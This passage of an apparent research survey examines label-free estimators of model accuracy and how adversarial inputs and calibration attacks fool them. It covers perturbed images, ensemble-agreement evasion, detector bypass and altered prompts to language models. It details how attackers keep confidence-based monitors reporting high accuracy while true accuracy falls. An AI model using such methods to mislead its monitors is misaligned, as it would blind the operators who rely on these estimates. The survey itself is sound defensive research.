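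Testing the assumption afterwards requires labels from the target data. If the measured error is far enough below the ceiling, the assumption held, except with a small probability that the tester chooses. Rosenfeld and Garg ran this test on ordinary shifts with at least 500 target inputs and set that probability at one in a million. They confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of the shifts using features and 25.7% using logits. The remaining cases were undecided, and no experiment showed the assumption to be false. The assumption concerns one model and one pair of datasets at a time, so passing the test on last month's natural shift doesn't show that it will hold under next month's attack.

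*ODD* (2025) extends the bound to cases where the true labeling differs between source and target data, as could happen with a question-answering assistant when the facts change. The extended bound adds a term, $\lambda$. When the two labelings are the same, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound reduces to the original. Since $\lambda$ depends on the true target labeling, an operator without labels has to assume its value. The extension also doesn't help with crafted inputs whose correct answers haven't changed.

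Rosenfeld and Garg did not test their bound on crafted inputs, so their results don't show how often a real attack would get past the critic. Researchers have tested some estimators on such inputs, including Projection Norm, which retrains a network on its own predictions and measures how far its weights move.

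## How estimators for language models work and how they were tested

Researchers usually test estimators for language models under milder conditions than an attack. They fit the estimator on some sets of questions, apply it to others, and compare its estimates with the true accuracy. This shows how well the estimator works on new subjects and levels of difficulty. But an adversarial input can be an easy question on a familiar subject that the model still gets wrong.

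### Estimating accuracy from a confidence profile

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*. They wanted to predict how well a language model would do on a new task when its prompt contained three to five worked examples. For each dataset, they recorded the model's confidence in every answer, sorted these values from low to high, and took 20 or 100 evenly spaced percentiles as the dataset's confidence profile. They then trained a much smaller model, which they call a meta-model, to predict accuracy from the profile. Each of its training examples was a whole dataset's profile paired with the language model's known accuracy on that dataset.

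A profile contains more information than average confidence (AC), which is only the mean. Suppose a model gives every answer in one dataset a confidence of 0.7, while in another it gives half the answers 0.95 and half 0.45. AC is 70% for both, but the meta-model can return different estimates if earlier datasets with profiles like these differed in accuracy.

Fu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 91 datasets, always estimating accuracy on datasets that the meta-model had not trained on. The datasets formed three collections: exam questions in 57 subjects (known as MMLU), 21 other multiple-choice sets, and 13 sets of short-answer questions. On average, the meta-model's estimates were as accurate as those from labeling 40 answers per dataset and reporting the share that are right. This is useful but not very precise, since a random sample of 40 answers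 misses a true accuracy of 40% by about six points on average.

The accuracy of the estimates varied a lot. For OPT-13B on the multiple-choice sets, the best meta-model had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.5 points. For LLaMA-13B on the same sets, the MAE was about 11 points, and labelling roughly a dozen answers would have done as well. The meta-model beat every simpler method in eight of the twelve combinations, but no method was reliable in all of them. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) was off by 20 to 38 points in every combination. Fu and colleagues fitted its threshold on one dataset at a time and averaged the resulting estimates, and a threshold that suited one task apparently worked poorly on another.

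Some of the smallest errors are weak evidence that an estimator works well. On MMLU, OPT-6.7B averaged 26.7% on questions with four options, barely above chance, and its accuracy hardly varied between subjects. Guessing the average accuracy of the other subjects therefore gave an MAE of 3.5 points, slightly better than the best meta-model's 3.8.

Fu and colleagues also used the meta-model to pick the best prompt for each dataset. Its choices achieved only 15.6% of the improvement that the best prompts would have brought. So the profile helped to distinguish between datasets but was weak at detecting differences within a dataset. An operator who monitors the same assistant from day to day needs the second ability at least as much as the first.

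### How Entropy Sentinel works

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, start from single answers instead. Their method needs one ordinary run of the model, with no repeated sampling and no second language model. At each step $t$ of an answer, it takes the probabilities $p_i^{(t)}$ of the 20 likeliest next tokens and computes their entropy:

$$\tilde H^{(t)} = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } 20} p_i^{(t)} \log p_i^{(t)} .$$

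The entropy is about 0.06 if one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, and 0.69 if two tokens have probability 0.5 each. Commercial interfaces expose the probabilities of at most twenty tokens, but using the whole vocabulary made little difference.

An answer of 300 tokens yields 300 entropies, while a longer one may yield 900. To compare answers of different lengths, the method reduces each to 17 numbers. Eleven describe the entropies: the highest, the mean, the standard deviation, five percentiles, two measures of the distribution's shape, and the sum. The other six come from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, such as the lowest probability and the geometric mean.

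Memoli Buffa and Del Corro use so many numbers because none of them works everywhere. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the sum of the entropies separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.91. The geometric mean of the token probabilities scored 0.41 on MATH and 0.33 on the school word problems of GSM8K. Guessing would score 0.5, so a score of 0.33 means that wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones. Nobody had tampered with the questions in either set.

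A small classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), then learns from labelled answers to turn the numbers into the probability that an answer is correct. The estimate for a slice is the average of these probabilities. Entropy Sentinel is therefore AC with a learned confidence, so the error formula $q(c-a)$ still applies, where $c$ is now the classifier's mean output on the crafted inputs.

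### How closely it followed accuracy

The main test used nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten science and mathematics benchmarks, from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. For each model, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained the classifier on each of the 385 possible groups of one to four benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the remaining benchmarks. Another language model marked the answers against the reference solutions, and its marks agreed with human judgment in 99% of the 1,000 cases checked by hand.

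The researchers chose two training pairs in advance. The better one combined GSM8K with OlympiadBench, so the classifier was trained on both easy and very hard questions. With ten of the 17 numbers as input, the MAE on the other eight benchmarks ranged from 3 to 15 points, depending on the model. The other pair, which was of medium difficulty, gave an MAE of 9 to 19 points.

| Model | MAE, better training pair | Median MAE, one training benchmark | Correlation with a judge's scores on chats |
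|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 20 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 23 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 23 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 26 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 22 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 27 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 21 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 24 | −0.22 |

*MAE in percentage points. The single-benchmark column covers all classifier designs.*

The choice of training data mattered far more than the design of the classifier. The median MAE was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 points with four. The worst single benchmark was LiveMathBench, on which the models averaged 11% correct, so the classifier was trained on very few correct answers and misjudged easier questions. A labelled set without crafted failures leaves a similar gap in the training data, but this experiment did not measure how much that increases the error.

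*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found a related weakness in trained estimators that score single answers. They learned which kinds of question were easy, and that knowledge did not transfer when the questions changed. The average log-probability of the tokens, which needs no training, did substantially better on the changed questions.

ATC also did much better here than in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. Its median MAE over all training groups was 8 points when applied to the highest entropy in each answer, compared with 13 for the random forest in the table's first column. Its median MAE was 17 when applied to the average log-probability of the tokens. ATC's error seems to depend heavily on which score it thresholds.

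A high correlation did not guarantee accurate estimates. For Phi-3.5-mini the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was 0.99 with either training pair, but the MAE was 3 points with one and 9 with the other. With the second pair, the estimates still rose and fell with accuracy but were at the wrong level. An operator could still use them to find the weakest topic, but they would be too inaccurate for an alarm set at 75%.

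The last column of the table comes from a test closer to everyday use. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had GPT-5.4-Mini score the responses in about 1,300 turns of real user conversations, in 11 categories, from 1 to 10. They trained on ten categories and predicted the scores in the eleventh. They adjusted the predictions for the average of the training categories, so the test measured whether the estimates rose and fell with GPT-5.4-Mini's scores, but not whether they were too high or too low overall.

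The correlation was clear for four of the nine models and too weak to distinguish from zero for the other five. Ministral 3 3B had one of the smallest errors on science and mathematics but the worst result on chats, where the estimates tended to be higher for the categories it handled worst. Success on questions with checkable answers is therefore poor evidence that the method will work on conversations. Even the good results show only agreement with one judge, and the classifier would also learn that judge's mistakes.

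### Average error and worst error

An operator who acts on a single estimate needs to know how wrong it can be, which MAE doesn't measure. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, and Fu and colleagues, plot some results for single datasets but give their numerical errors as averages. The largest error must be at least as large as the average, so GPT-OSS-20B's MAE of 15 points means that the estimate for at least one benchmark was off by 15 points or more.

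*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) reports the worst errors. Its method is to ask a model a question directly, then split the question into two steps and check whether the answers agree. When asked directly who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to, one model named Clark Gable, her co-star. When asked in two steps, it identified Vivien Leigh and then named her real husbands, and the mismatch between the answers revealed the error.

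They tested this method on twelve models and four sets of multi-step questions. For each set, they estimated each model's accuracy from a line relating agreement to accuracy, fitted on the other eleven models. The average error over all 48 estimates was 3.0 points. On three of the sets, the worst error was between 5.2 and 6.9 points. On DROP, a reading-comprehension set with many numerical answers, the average error was 4.7 points and the worst was 13.1, large enough that a fall in accuracy from 84% to 71% could go unnoticed.

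These figures also come from favorable conditions. Fitting the line requires the true accuracy of eleven models on the same questions, so someone must already have the answers. The method therefore suits an operator testing a new model on old questions, but not one who has only unlabelled traffic. The DROP result depended on treating "2" and "two" as the same answer. Under a stricter scoring rule, the correlation between agreement and accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.37.

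Ordinary self-consistency, with ten samples per question, had an average error of 4.6 points in the same test. Bottman and colleagues note that a model's answers vary as little between samples when it is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. In Ding's data, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Other recent tests report averages or correlations. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, averaged over models and shifts, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. The method's theoretical guarantee no longer applies once the data shift. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) tested four models on ten datasets and found that the ratio of consistent to inconsistent answers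 correlated strongly with accuracy. The ratio is therefore a reasonable way to choose between models, but the correlation doesn't limit how wrong a single estimate can be.

Even ranking slices of data by accuracy can be hard. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used a second model to predict which of a text classifier's answers were wrong, then ranked domains by the number of predicted errors. For tweets from 15 American cities, the best predictor's ranking had an average correlation of 0.635 with the true ranking. For 15 categories of Amazon reviews, the same predictor's average correlation was −0.015, and the highest among the other predictors was 0.392. Accuracy varied less between the review categories, so small estimation errors were enough to change the order.

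In another experiment, Rammouz and colleagues added errors artificially. The rankings held up better when they added errors to inputs where the second model already predicted mistakes than when they added them at random. They did not test adding errors where the second model predicts none, which is where an attacker has reason to cause them.

### What the test questions included

None of the ten benchmarks used for Entropy Sentinel consists of questions chosen because a model had failed them. The closest are SVAMP and GSM-Symbolic, which rewrite existing word problems to check whether models can really solve them. Fu and colleagues' 21 multiple-choice sets include four closer matches, CODAH, SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, whose makers wrote or filtered questions to make them hard for earlier models. But those models predate OPT and LLaMA, and the published averages combine these four sets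 with the other 17, so they don't show whether the estimates were too high on the adversarial ones.

Both papers also test each dataset as a whole. Neither tests a set of ordinary questions in which a tenth have been replaced with inputs that make the particular model fail, and neither tests inputs altered to raise the estimate. A very hard benchmark can't replace these tests, because hard questions tend to raise the entropy of a model's answers, which gives the classifier a signal to detect, while a crafted question may leave the entropy low.

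### Why noise averages out and an attack does not

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that their estimates for whole benchmarks could be good even when the classifier barely separated right answers from wrong ones. With the two training pairs, differences in AUROC explained only 0.5% and 9.7% of the variation in benchmark error. They attribute this to the scores being noisy but roughly calibrated, so that errors on single answers cancel out.

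As an extreme example, suppose a classifier gives every answer a probability of 0.70, and 70% of the answers are right. Its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Each right answer's score is 0.30 too low and each wrong answer's is 0.70 too high, but the average score equals the accuracy. If the answers are independent, chance typically moves the accuracy of a slice of 100 answers by about 4.6 percentage points either way, and that of a slice of 8,000 by about 0.5.

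The errors cancel only if those in each direction balance, and they may not, even without an attacker. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) had language models predict yes-or-no outcomes from rows of data in 31 datasets covering finance, medicine and other fields. Within a task, the predicted probabilities were often consistently too high or too low. These are probabilities of an outcome, not of a correct answer, but averaging works the same way. The mean over 1,000 rows would be a precise but wrong estimate of how common the outcome is.

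An attacker supplies errors that all go one way. Suppose the attacker makes 10% of the answers wrong and each still gets a score of 0.70. True accuracy falls to 63% and the estimate stays at 70%. On a slice of $n$ answers, the error has two parts:

$$\text{estimate} - \text{accuracy} = \underbrace{\text{noise from ordinary answers}}_{\text{shrinks as } 1/\sqrt{n}} \;+\; \underbrace{q\,(c-a)}_{\text{does not depend on } n} .$$

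The second part is 7 points here. With 100 answers, the noise is typically 4.3 points and may partly hide it. With 8,000, the noise falls to 0.5 points, and the estimate stays close to the wrong figure. Collecting more traffic doesn't correct this as long as the attacker's share stays the same.

Poor separation of right and wrong answers is harmless while the errors in the scores cancel out, but it matters a great deal under attack. Suppose the earlier attack lowers a calibrated classifier's accuracy from 80% to 72%, and the new errors look just like the model's ordinary ones. The estimate would also fall to 72% if the classifier separated right from wrong answers perfectly, but would stay at 80% if it couldn't separate them at all. With partial separation, where ordinary errors score 0.60 on average, the estimate would be 78%.

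So an estimator can have a low MAE on natural benchmarks and still offer almost no protection against an attack. An attacker may also be able to influence the scores directly. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that changes in prompt instructions or answer format can shift the entropies without changing the model's ability, and they advise retraining the classifier when the operator changes the setup. But a user who writes part of the prompt can also change the instructions and format, and the operator won't know to retrain.

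## Experiments with perturbed inputs to classifiers

Some researchers have tested estimators on images altered to make a classifier fail. In the most direct test, Yu, Yang and colleagues (*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, 2022) altered every image in the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then used label-free estimators to predict the classifier's error rate. Under the strongest attack, the classifier got every image wrong, but the confidence-based methods estimated an error rate below zero.

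### When every answer is wrong

The attacker in this test had full access to the network and could change each colour value in an image by up to a set limit. The limits ranged from 0.25 to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a person would still see the same photograph. Yu and colleagues converted each estimator's score into an error rate using a straight line fitted on ordinary corruptions of the same photographs, such as blur, snow and noise.

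| Largest change per colour value | True error | AC | ATC | Disagreement of two networks | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 96.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 99.9 | −6.2 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 26.4 |
| 8 | 100.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | – | 28.1 |

*True and estimated error rates, in percent.*

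The negative figures come from extending the line beyond the data used to fit it, but they arose because the network was more confident about the altered images, all of which it misclassified, than about the originals. No image fell below the threshold used by average thresholded confidence (ATC), so without the conversion, ATC would have given an accuracy estimate of 100% when the true accuracy was 0%.

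Weak attacks were easier to notice than strong ones. With changes of at most 0.25 steps, the error estimate from average confidence (AC) rose from 3.5% to 19.3%, well below the true error of 31.4% but high enough to suggest a problem. With changes of up to one step, the true error was 96%, but the AC estimate no longer gave any warning, probably because a small change moves an image just across the decision boundary, where the network is unsure, while a larger one moves it deep into the wrong class. Disagreement between two networks still revealed slightly stronger attacks than AC did, but it also stopped working as the changes grew, presumably because perturbations that misled one network misled the other in the same way.

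The attack was designed only to make the classifier give wrong answers, not to fool the accuracy estimators. The classifier's high confidence in those answers was a by-product. An attacker who also wanted to fool a particular estimator could add that goal to the search.

The test did not mix attacked images with ordinary ones, but we can calculate what AC would estimate for such a mixture. If a tenth of the images came from the strongest attack and the rest were unperturbed, the true error would be 15.0% and AC would estimate 2.5%, which is lower than the 3.5% it estimates with no attack.

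### How Projection Norm works

Projection Norm, the method that Yu and colleagues proposed, was the only one to give a substantial error estimate under the strongest attack. It has three steps:

1. The operator runs the classifier on the new inputs and treats its answers as labels.
2. The operator takes a fresh copy of the network, as it was before it learned the task, and trains it on the new inputs with those labels.
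3. The operator measures how far the weights of this network, $\tilde\theta$, lie from the weights of a reference network, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, trained in the same way on an equal number of original labelled images:

$$\text{ProjNorm} = \lVert \theta_{\text{ref}} - \tilde\theta \rVert_2 .$$

If the new inputs resemble the old ones, the two networks learn much the same thing and the distance is small. A large distance suggests a high error rate.

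Yu and colleagues use a linear model to explain why this can reveal errors that confidence can't. In their example, every input has 1,500 features, but the last 500 are always zero in the training data. The true label depends on the sign of the sum of the first and last features. Since the last feature never varies in training, the model learns to give it no weight. In the new data, the last 500 features vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model makes mistakes because it ignores one of the two features that determine the label.

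If the model has otherwise learned the first feature perfectly, its error rate is $\arctan(\sigma)/\pi$, which is 25% when $\sigma$ is 1 and about 40% when $\sigma$ is 3. But the model's outputs depend only on the first 1,000 features, which are distributed as before. AC, ATC and any other method that uses only the outputs will therefore give the same estimate whatever $\sigma$ is.

The general version fits in one line. Let $\theta_\star$ be the true weights, $\tilde X$ the new inputs, and $P$ the projection onto the directions that occur in the training data. Then

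$$\text{outputs} = \tilde X P\,\theta_\star, \qquad \text{errors} = \tilde X (I - P)\,\theta_\star .$$

The errors come from the part of $\theta_\star$ that the outputs do not reflect. Projection Norm can respond to the unfamiliar directions because it trains a model on the inputs themselves. The retrained model uses both old and new features to reproduce the original model's predictions, so its weights move away from those of the reference model.

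On ordinary corruptions of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Projection Norm explained 97% of the variation in error and ATC explained 94%. The mistakes of AC, ATC and entropy were correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, so an operator gains little by checking one of these methods against another. Projection Norm's mistakes were almost unrelated to theirs.

In the stress test, Projection Norm barely detected the weakest attack, estimating 7.2% error when the true error was 31.4%, but AC's warning was clearest there. An operator watching both would have seen a large rise in at least one of them at every attack strength. Even so, an estimate of 28.1% is poor when the true error is 100%, and the experiment did not include perturbations designed to evade Projection Norm.

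The method needs the network's weights and a fairly large batch of inputs. On CIFAR-100, the share of variation it explained fell from 94% with 1,000 images to 47% with 100, so it can't be used on small slices. It also tends to overestimate error when only the mix of classes has changed.

### Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them

Guillory and colleagues also report results on an "adversarial" shift, but with unaltered images. They used ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs whose makers consulted a classifier's predictions to find images that ImageNet models get wrong. Average accuracy was 87 points lower than on the standard images, so it can't have been much above 13%.

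On this set, the difference of confidences (DoC) had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 38.9 points and AC had an MAE of 47.6, both more than five times as large as on the ordinary natural shifts. Because accuracy was so close to zero, errors this large must be almost entirely overestimates. DoC's error fell to 29.3 points when Guillory and colleagues fitted its regression on natural shifts instead of artificial corruptions, but its estimates were still too inaccurate to act on.

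AC did at least fall along with accuracy on ImageNet-A. An estimate that assumed no change would have been 87 points too high, so AC captured nearly half of the drop. Under the strongest perturbations in the stress test, AC rose as accuracy fell. The difference makes sense, because the photographs in ImageNet-A only had to produce wrong answers, while an optimised perturbation can keep raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer after the answer has changed. A good result on naturally hard images is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will withstand optimised perturbations.

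### Attacks that leave the answers alone

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested this on two image networks, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer (ViT). In their main experiments, the attacker could only submit images and read the outputs. Some attacks lowered the confidence of every answer and some raised it. Another, which they call maximum miscalibration, lowered the confidence of right answers and raised that of wrong ones. The attacker needs the true labels to do this.

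Obadinma and colleagues report the mean confidence before and after each attack, which is the accuracy that AC would have estimated.

| Network and images | True accuracy | AC, no attack | AC, confidence lowered | AC, confidence raised | AC, maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 99.6 | 50.2 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5 | 88.2 | 40.4 | 97.4 | 43.1 |
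| ResNet, everyday objects | 96.6 | 93.6 | 60.5 | 99.2 | 61.8 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 97.2 | 98.0 | 59.1 | 99.8 | 59.7 |

*All figures in percent.*

Lowering the ResNet's confidence on CIFAR-100 images reduced AC to 46.5%, a false alarm, since the model still classified 88.1% of them correctly. Raising confidence made AC 11.5 points too high, close to the maximum of 11.9. As long as the model's answers stay the same, AC can't overstate accuracy by more than the error rate. Raising confidence is therefore most dangerous when the model is already doing badly. If a new camera has cut a classifier's accuracy to 50%, an attacker who raises its confidence could bring AC close to 100%.

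Maximum miscalibration was the worst attack by the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), which it raised from 0.05 to 0.61 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. But it distorted average confidence (AC) slightly less than lowering every confidence did, because the raised confidences offset some of the lowered ones. In an extreme case, the two would almost cancel out. Suppose a model with 100 classes is right half the time, and an attacker gives every right answer a confidence of 0.01 and every wrong one a confidence of 1. The ECE is 0.995, about as bad as it can be, but AC is 50.5%, half a point above the true accuracy.

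False alarms also took fewer queries to cause. For CIFAR-100 images on which the ViT was about 90% confident, lowering the confidence by ten points took a median of 9 queries, while trying to raise it by ten points took 884. A limit on repeated queries would hinder attempts to raise confidence much more than attempts to lower it.

Attacks aimed at one network did less harm to another. When Obadinma and colleagues lowered the ViT's confidence and gave the same images to the ResNet, the ResNet's ECE rose to between 0.10 and 0.20, compared with 0.54 when they attacked it directly. When they averaged the outputs of the two networks, the pair's mean confidence fell from 92% to 71% in one version of the attack and to 64% in another. They take this as a sign that ensembles don't fully protect against the attack. But the pair's ECE was at most 0.09, and AC can't differ from the true accuracy by more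 than the ECE. Much of the fall in mean confidence, and so in AC, must therefore have reflected a real fall in accuracy.

### Detectors and repairs

Detectors built for ordinary attacks often missed attacks that only raised the classifier's confidence. SpectralDefense separated altered CIFAR-100 images from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, when the attacker wanted wrong answers. When the attacker only raised the confidence, it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.94 against an attacker who had full access to the network and used a different method.

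Temperature scaling, the usual fix for miscalibration, gave no protection. After the maximum miscalibration attack, a temperature-scaled ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.64 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images with their correct labels, reduced the ECE to 0.43 but lowered accuracy by nine points.

The best result, 0.22, came from compression scaling, a method that Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks. It raises low confidences into a narrow, high range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and that a low confidence probably results from the attack. This is risky when estimating accuracy, because if the model starts failing and its confidence falls, compression scaling will push the confidence back up and hide part of the failure.

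### Making several networks agree

Operators sometimes run several networks, or one network several times with random parts switched off (dropout), and use the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. An early detector built on dropout rejected 96% of altered CIFAR-10 images, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A later attack that also reduced the spread got past it 98% of the time, although it needed notably larger changes to the images. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) recounts this history and then considers an attacker who wants only to reduce the spread, whether or not the answers are right.

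The attacker had full access to every network. On CIFAR-10, the attacks left accuracy unchanged but removed almost all of the spread in the predictions. An ensemble of five separately trained networks was the least robust of the methods tested. The variance of its predictions fell to the order of 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times lower than for networks trained with dropout. Agreement among five networks therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can examine all five. The tests on the ViT and ResNet pair suggest that agreement helps more when the attacker has tailored the images to only one of the networks.

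Ledda and colleagues also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never learned. Without the attack, the networks were less certain about the unfamiliar images, so an operator could set those aside first. After the attack, the networks were more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones, so the operator would have set aside the familiar ones instead. The paper reports these results only as curves, but an example shows the possible effect on AC. No answer to an unfamiliar image can be right, so accuracy on the mixture is at most 40%. If the mean confidence were 0.95, AC would overestimate accuracy by at least 55 points.

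Their experiments also support the explanation for the pattern in the stress test. In attacks meant to change the answer, uncertainty first rises as the image approaches and crosses the boundary, then falls as the networks settle on the wrong class.

### Training a network to resist

Adversarial training has an odd side effect that bears directly on AC. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, prove for an idealised problem with two classes that it makes a network underconfident. If the true probability of a class is $z$ and an attacker can shift the network's output by up to $\beta$, the network does best in training by reporting

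$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z - 1).$$

With $z$ at 0.9 and $\beta$ at 0.2, the network reports 0.74.

They then attacked 23 publicly available networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. They measured a signed calibration error, whose sign shows whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. This is the error of AC, apart from a small difference in binning. The DoC column below shows the error that remains if the operator corrects for each network's usual bias on clean images.

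| Network | AC, no attack | AC, confidence lowered | AC, confidence raised | DoC, confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −39 | −44 | −29 | +10 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | −9 | −22 | +6 | +15 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −6 | −20 | +20 | +26 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, faster training method | +1 | −11 | +28 | +27 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | −16 | −24 | −2 | +14 |

*Error of the estimate in percentage points; a plus sign means that it is too high.*

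Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks resist attacks on uncertainty without any special defence. For AC, part of this resistance is only a bias towards underestimating accuracy. Its estimate for the ResNet-18 started 39 points too low, so the attack never pushed it above the true accuracy. DoC removes that bias, and the same attack made its estimate 10 points too high. Across the ImageNet networks, raising the confidence made DoC's estimates 9 to 27 points too high.

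In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that change a classifier's confidence but leave its answers unchanged. One attack raised the confidence of an adversarially trained ImageNet network, which unintentionally corrected its underconfidence and reduced its calibration error from 9.0% to 0.9%. A different attack raised an ordinary network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%.

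### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every possible attack up to a given size. They start from a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and combines the results. For many images, existing theorems guarantee that no perturbation smaller than a radius $R$ can change the answer. They also give a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ on how far the perturbation can move the confidence. The size of a perturbation here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

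These limits lead to an exact bound on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The worst an attacker can do is push each right answer down to its lower limit and each wrong answer up to its upper limit:

$$\text{worst Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Bigr].$$

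For example, a classifier might give one right answer with confidence 0.9 and limits of 0.70 and 0.97, and one wrong answer with confidence 0.6 and limits of 0.40 and 0.85. The Brier score is 0.185 without an attack and at most 0.406 with one. AC is 75% without an attack, and the same limits keep it between 55% and 91% with one.

Bounding the ECE is harder because an answer can move from one bin to another when its confidence changes. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and use a numerical solver to look for the worst combination. The solver may miss the true worst case, so its result is an approximate certificate rather than a strict guarantee.

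The certificates quickly become loose. The table covers CIFAR-10 networks whose certified accuracy is close to the best. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network is guaranteed to classify correctly within the radius. The last column shows the best result after additional training on attacks against calibration.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, calibration training |
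|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The error of AC can't exceed the ECE, so if the solver has found the worst case, AC would stay within about 10 points of the true accuracy at a radius of 0.05. But spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that radius allows each colour value to change by only about a quarter of a step, the same as the weakest attack in the stress test. A radius of 1.00 allows about 4.6 steps, and AC could then be off by around 50 points. The additional training helped at the larger radii on CIFAR-10 but made a difference of only 1 to 2% on ImageNet.

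The certificates apply only to images whose answers can't change within the radius, so an operator would have to treat the others separately. They also take a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The certificates cover only small changes to an existing image, so they don't guard against someone who submits a new, unperturbed photograph that the network already gets wrong, like those in ImageNet-A.

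## Experiments with altered prompts to language models

Perturbed images caused classifiers to make wrong predictions with high confidence. A language model's stated confidence is separate from its answer, so an attack on the answer could raise, lower or not change that confidence. Few experiments report both accuracy and confidence before and after an attack. In the clearest case, accuracy fell by 13 to 14.5 points and average stated confidence fell by less than 5 points.

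### Attacks that aim only at wrong answers

That case comes from Obadinma and Zhu (2025), *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. They asked two models to label 137 film reviews as positive or negative, first in their original wording and then in altered versions from AdvGLUE. The makers of this benchmark changed words and sentences to mislead a range of language models, without taking confidence into account.

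They asked the model for its confidence in four ways: it gave an answer and a confidence score together, reasoned before giving them, gave a score for each step of its reasoning, or answered three times so that the scores could be averaged. The average confidence (AC) estimate would have been the mean of these scores. The last column shows the difference of confidences (DoC), with the original reviews as the labelled set.

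| Model and way of asking | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | AC, original | AC, altered | DoC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, at once | 100.0 | 86.3 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
| GPT-3.5, after reasoning | 100.0 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 89.7 | 96.2 |
| GPT-3.5, for every step | 100.0 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 85.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-3.5, three answers | 100.0 | 85.5 | 94.6 | 90.7 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, at once | 61.8 | 42.0 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
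| Llama-3-8B, after reasoning | 44.3 | 42.0 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, for every step | 49.0 | 48.1 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, three answers | 51.9 | 51.9 | 74.6 | 69.6 | 46.9 |

*All figures in percent.*

For GPT-3.5, AC's estimate is within about five points of the true accuracy, but only because it was too low before the prompts were altered. DoC corrects for that initial underestimate and overstates accuracy by 9 to 11 points. An operator comparing one day with the next would see estimated accuracy fall by two to five points and might well ignore it.

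If GPT-3.5 kept its average confidence of 92.7% on the reviews it still got right, its confidence in the wrong answers in the first row must have averaged about 76%. AC therefore still counted each wrong answer, on average, as about three quarters of a right one.

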